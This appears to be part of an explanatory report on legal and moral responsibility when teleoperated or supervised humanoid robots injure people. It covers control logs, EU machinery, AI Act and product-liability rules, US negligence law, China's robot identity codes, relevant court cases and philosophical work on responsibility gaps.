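The palms moved 0.2 seconds after the switch, too soon for the pilot to have reacted to anything that happened after the switch. They probably moved because the pilot's hands were further apart than the robot's, a mismatch that good takeover software prevents. If the entry at 1.4 seconds is missing, the pilot seems to have had control for half a second and then let go of the dish.

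The robot and the pilot's station also have to synchronise their clocks and record any remaining difference. If the station's clock runs 0.6 seconds ahead of the robot's, the log shows the button press at 1.7 seconds, after the palms opened, and the software seems to have dropped the dish unaided.

Under supervised autonomy, the record of what was on the supervisor's screen is the log entry most likely to be missing. A robot may record when it sent an alarm, but that doesn't prove that the alarm appeared on the screen or that the supervisor wasn't already dealing with a more serious one.

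The manufacturer often keeps the log on its own servers, even though the log may show that the manufacturer was at fault. The rental contract should give the hotel and the service company their own copies, in a format that reveals later changes.

### European rules on machines and their supervisors

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027. It covers the design of new machines, and machines that manufacturers placed on the market before that date can stay under the older directive. Its safety annex describes roles close to the three modes. A "driver" is an operator responsible for moving a machine, including by remote control. "Autonomous mobile machinery" has a mode in which it provides all the essential safety functions in its area "without permanent interaction of an operator". A "supervisor" is responsible for overseeing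 such a machine through a "supervisory function", meaning occasional remote surveillance with alerts and limited orders.

Section 3.2.4 of that annex allows the supervisory function to be used only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the protective devices must be working. The function must give a "complete and accurate view" of the machine and warn of dangerous situations, including imminent ones. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

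| What the person is doing | Likely role under the regulation |
|---|---|
| Direct piloting | Driver |
| Pilot-assist | Probably driver, although the text doesn't mention shared control |
| Watching a robot that works on its own | Supervisor |
| Taking over the robot's arms to finish a task | Probably driver, because this goes beyond the supervisor's three permitted actions |

A takeover is therefore probably a change of operating mode. The regulation requires the selected mode to override every other mode except the emergency stop. When a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. This suits a handover, but it is less clear how the rule applies when two commands are blended, unless the manufacturer treats blending as a separate mode.

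The last sentence of Section 3.2.4 also affects robots that lose their link. If a broken link means that the supervisory function isn't active, a humanoid in the EU would not be allowed to finish its delivery alone, even inside a fenced area and with the site's approval. It would have to reach a safe state and stop.

Other parts of the regulation also apply to the dish. Control systems must prevent a "piece held by the machinery" from falling, and the regulation repeats this in its rules on power cuts and network failures. Operators' work should not include "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which supervisors do badly, but the annex defines operators and supervisors separately, so this rule may not protect supervisors. The requirements also allow for the state of the art, so if no manufacturer can yet guarantee a grip on wet dishes, a manufacturer must get as close as it can.

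The regulation requires much less logging than the dish case needs. Machines must be able to log each upload of safety software for five years, along with data on any "intervention". Elsewhere the text uses that word for changes to software or hardware, so it probably doesn't cover a pilot's takeover. A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also record how its safety software makes decisions and keep those records for one year. Both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies. These rules give the visitor no right to see the records, which might not include the grip command if the grip software isn't a safety system.

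Manufacturers can no longer certify safety functions based on machine learning by themselves and will have to bring in an outside body, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) from Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that several industry associations asked for the rules on tampering and control systems to start later, on 11 December 2027, while European trade unions opposed any delay. The request seems to have failed. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August note from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, still gives January 2027 as the start date.

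Home robots may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. Whether a NEO sold in Europe would need a supervisory function therefore depends on whether it counts as a household appliance. A vacuum cleaner clearly does, but the question is untested for a walking robot with hands.

### Whether the AI Act's oversight rule applies

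Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, overrule it, and stop it safely. These requirements fit the job of supervising a humanoid well, but Article 14 has not applied directly to machinery since the summer.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112 as the provisions that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. The European Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. What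 they will require for humanoids will not be known until the Commission drafts them.

The amendment leaves a possible gap for site operators. It requires the Commission to reflect the Act's requirements for the systems themselves, including Article 14, and four further articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It doesn't list Article 26, under which an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the right skills, training and authority. A hotel's duty to have a competent supervisor may therefore rest on ordinary workplace and negligence law.

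Article 14 could still apply to some robots in other ways. From 2 December 2027 it covers sensitive uses that the Act lists separately, such as managing workers, so a humanoid that also rated hotel staff could be covered for that function. Radio equipment also remains among the products to which Article 14 applies directly, from 2 August 2028. This might cover a home robot that counts as an appliance with Wi-Fi, if its AI is a safety component and the law requires outside certification. No authority appears to have ruled on either possibility for a humanoid.

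### Compensation under the EU's new liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes who has to pay for harm from defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical humanoids in the same room could come under different laws.

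Under the directive, the visitor has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, according to Chambers' *Defective by design*. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) reports that the directive also covers software and AI, and extends liability to updates. If last week's update lowered the grip force from 60 newtons to 40, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the robot wasn't defective when it left the factory.

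The log matters here because defendants must disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose that evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The Machinery Regulation's rule on held objects could be such a rule, which would help the visitor a great deal. A claimant generally has three years to sue, but the safety-decision records need to last only one, so they may be gone before the claim is made.

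The strength of the visitor's claim against the manufacturer depends on the mode. Under supervised autonomy, the visitor has a good case because the product chose the grip and the route. Under direct piloting, a pilot's bad decision isn't a product defect, even if the pilot works for the manufacturer. The visitor would have to argue that the controls were defective because they gave no sense of touch, or sue the service company for its pilot's carelessness. Under pilot-assist, the claim may depend on the two grip commands in the log.

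If a defect and a pilot's mistake both caused the injury, the manufacturer must still pay the visitor in full under the directive, but can then try to recover a share from the service company. Each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

### Negligence, employers and products in the United States

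The United States has no federal liability law for humanoids. The visitor would rely mainly on state law and could sue several parties at once.

To win a negligence claim, the visitor has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

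cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose the robot carries heavy dishes past guests 3,000 times a year, and each trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone. That is 0.03 injuries a year, or $3,000 in expected harm if each injury costs $100,000. A trolley that prevents most of the injuries for $500 a year is worth buying, so a hotel without one would look careless. A second supervisor at $60,000 a year would cost more than the expected harm, even if the hotel had ten such robots and the harm came to $30,000. Juries rarely do this calculation and seldom have such exact figures, but the example suggests that a court may ask about trolleys, routes and lids before it asks about staffing.

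An employer is liable for the carelessness of employees who are doing their job, so the visitor would normally sue the service company rather than the pilot. Companies are generally not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, so the pilot's contract matters. If the hotel's manager told the pilot which way to walk the robot, a court might treat the hotel as the pilot's temporary employer. Courts developed that idea for borrowed workers such as crane drivers, but no published ruling appears to apply it to someone who pilots a robot from another country. The hotel also has its own duty to keep its dining room reasonably safe.

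Product liability covers manufacturing defects, bad designs and missing warnings. In many states, a claimant who alleges a bad design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a sensor that detects slipping. Companies that lease products as a business are often liable for defects too, so the owner may have to pay even though it never operated the robot. Courts are divided on whether software alone is a product, but software built into a robot should raise less doubt. Workers' compensation would usually prevent a cook with the same broken foot from suing their employer, but not from suing the manufacturer.

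Under the federal courts' rules, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records, such as robot logs, were unfavourable to a party that destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Failing to record the pilot's command in the first place does not automatically have that consequence.

### China's standards and robot identity codes

China has begun with standards and traceability. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes a framework that more than 120 institutions, companies and users developed under the industry ministry's technical committee. It has six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The safety and ethics standards cover the robot's whole life. The framework is a plan for organising standards, so it doesn't determine who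 pays when a robot injures someone.

In June 2026 a management platform for humanoids opened in Beijing. The draft rules behind it would require an identity code for every humanoid, as Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) reports. The code will have 29 characters:

| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
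| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Model |
| 13–29 | The individual robot |

The platform tracks a robot from development to recycling, and one of its stated aims is clear accountability. The code would help an investigator find the manufacturer, the maintenance history and other robots of the same model. That is useful in a country where more than 140 companies released over 330 models in 2025. But the code doesn't identify the person driving the robot. Unless the platform stores control logs, an investigator couldn't tell from it whether a pilot or the software chose the grip.

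China's Civil Code would govern compensation, but only through general rules that are not specific to humanoids. Employers are liable for harm that their staff cause at work, and can recover the money from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Producers are liable for defective products, and the injured person can claim from the seller instead. How courts will divide responsibility for an accident between a pilot and a learned policy is untested in China, as it is in Europe and America.

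### Actual cases, and what is proven

No court or regulator appears to have published a finding that a general-purpose humanoid injured someone. That isn't good evidence of safety, because few humanoids work near the public and companies don't have to publish every accident.

The best-known lawsuit about humanoid safety concerns a dismissal rather than an injury. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, alleged that the company had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut into a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

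Robots simpler than humanoids have led to injury claims. A woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its delivery robots knocked her down in autumn 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company for Repeatedly Striking* (Cortright, 2026) reports that she alleges the robot hit her repeatedly, and that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a collision with a robot. These are still allegations, but if the Arizona robot did hit the woman more than once, its log should record whether software or a remote person ordered the later movements.

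Courts and investigators have gone further in deciding who is answerable for harm caused by cars. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, also in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road while looking at a phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their complacency. Prosecutors had already decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years of probation.

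In 2025, a jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had Autopilot on, looked down for a dropped phone and had a foot on the accelerator. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had said it couldn't find a key recording of crash data, but an expert working for the victims' side recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had hidden it.

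The split between driver and software in a car looks much like pilot-assist, with both contributing to one movement. It is a limited guide to humanoids, because a driver sits in the car and has a clear legal duty to watch the road, while a pilot with a narrow camera view or a supervisor with ten robots has less information and less time.

### What a supervisor of ten robots can fairly answer for

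A court can order someone to pay compensation without deciding who deserves blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame when a machine that learns causes harm.

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that a person can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have real control over it. Machines that learn weaken both conditions, because their makers don't write the rules the machines end up following and their users can't predict how they will behave. The machine can't bear the blame either. If a machine causes harm and nobody meets the conditions, holding someone responsible is unjust.

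The supervisor of ten robots seems to fit this description. They didn't choose the 40-newton force, couldn't have predicted it and had two seconds to react while busy elsewhere. The engineers who trained the policy didn't choose it either.

One reply is that people can foresee that drops will happen without predicting any particular one. Suppose tests show that the policy drops one dish in 10,000. If ten robots each carry 30 dishes a day, they will drop one about every 33 days. A manager who knows this and still sends the robots past seated guests has made an ordinary, blameworthy decision. The reply works well for software that stays fixed between tested updates. It is weaker for a robot that keeps learning on site, because its tested failure rate may no longer apply, although someone also decided to let it keep learning.

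Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), arguing that the ways people already hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases. John Danaher had earlier argued that injured people often look for someone who deserves punishment, which compensation doesn't give them, and that with robots there may be no suitable person. He called this a "retribution gap". In the dish case, the visitor may get a cheque from the manufacturer and still feel that nobody has answered for the injury.

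Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that the wrong person would be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that human operators can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology's reputation. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although confusing displays and automation had influenced what the operators did.

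The supervisor is in this position. An incomplete log would show an alarm, a name and no response. It would leave out the nine other robots, the service company's decision to assign them all to one person, and the fact that almost no one could have responded in two seconds. The Uber case is similar in some ways. Only the driver was criminally convicted, although investigators had also found serious failings at the company.

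Operators are sometimes at fault, which is a fair objection to Elish. Uber's driver was looking at a phone, which is different from being overloaded. Investigators can use the idea of a crumple zone to decide where to look, but not to settle a case. A better test is whether an attentive, trained person with the same screen, the same number of robots and the same warning would have prevented the harm. A supervisor who had 20 seconds to act, no other alarms and a working stop button is at least partly answerable.

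In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard with two conditions for avoiding both problems. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. "Tracing" means that its actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. Under this standard, steering the robot is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

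The hotel's robots fail the tracking condition if nothing in their software reflects the reason any waiter would have for not carrying a heavy dish close to a guest. The robots would come closer to meeting the condition, even with nobody watching, if a rule kept their loaded hands a metre away from people. Responsibility also can't be traced to the supervisor if the service company never explained how the grip works or what it can't hold. It may be traceable to the operations manager who read the test results, approved the job and set the ratio of ten to one.

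Critics find the conditions hard to measure. People's reasons conflict, as when the hotel wants fast service and the guest wants distance. The theory also sets no standard for how reliably a robot has to respond to those reasons. An engineer who understood the danger but could not stop the launch could still satisfy the tracing condition. In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the idea more practical by proposing several properties, including that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

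A service company can settle who is answerable before anything goes wrong. If it wants a supervisor to answer for ten robots, it has to give the supervisor the authority to refuse an eleventh, slow all ten when alarms start to pile up, and take a robot off a job it keeps doing badly. If only a manager can make those decisions, the manager should answer for them, and the log should record the manager's name beside the staffing ratio.
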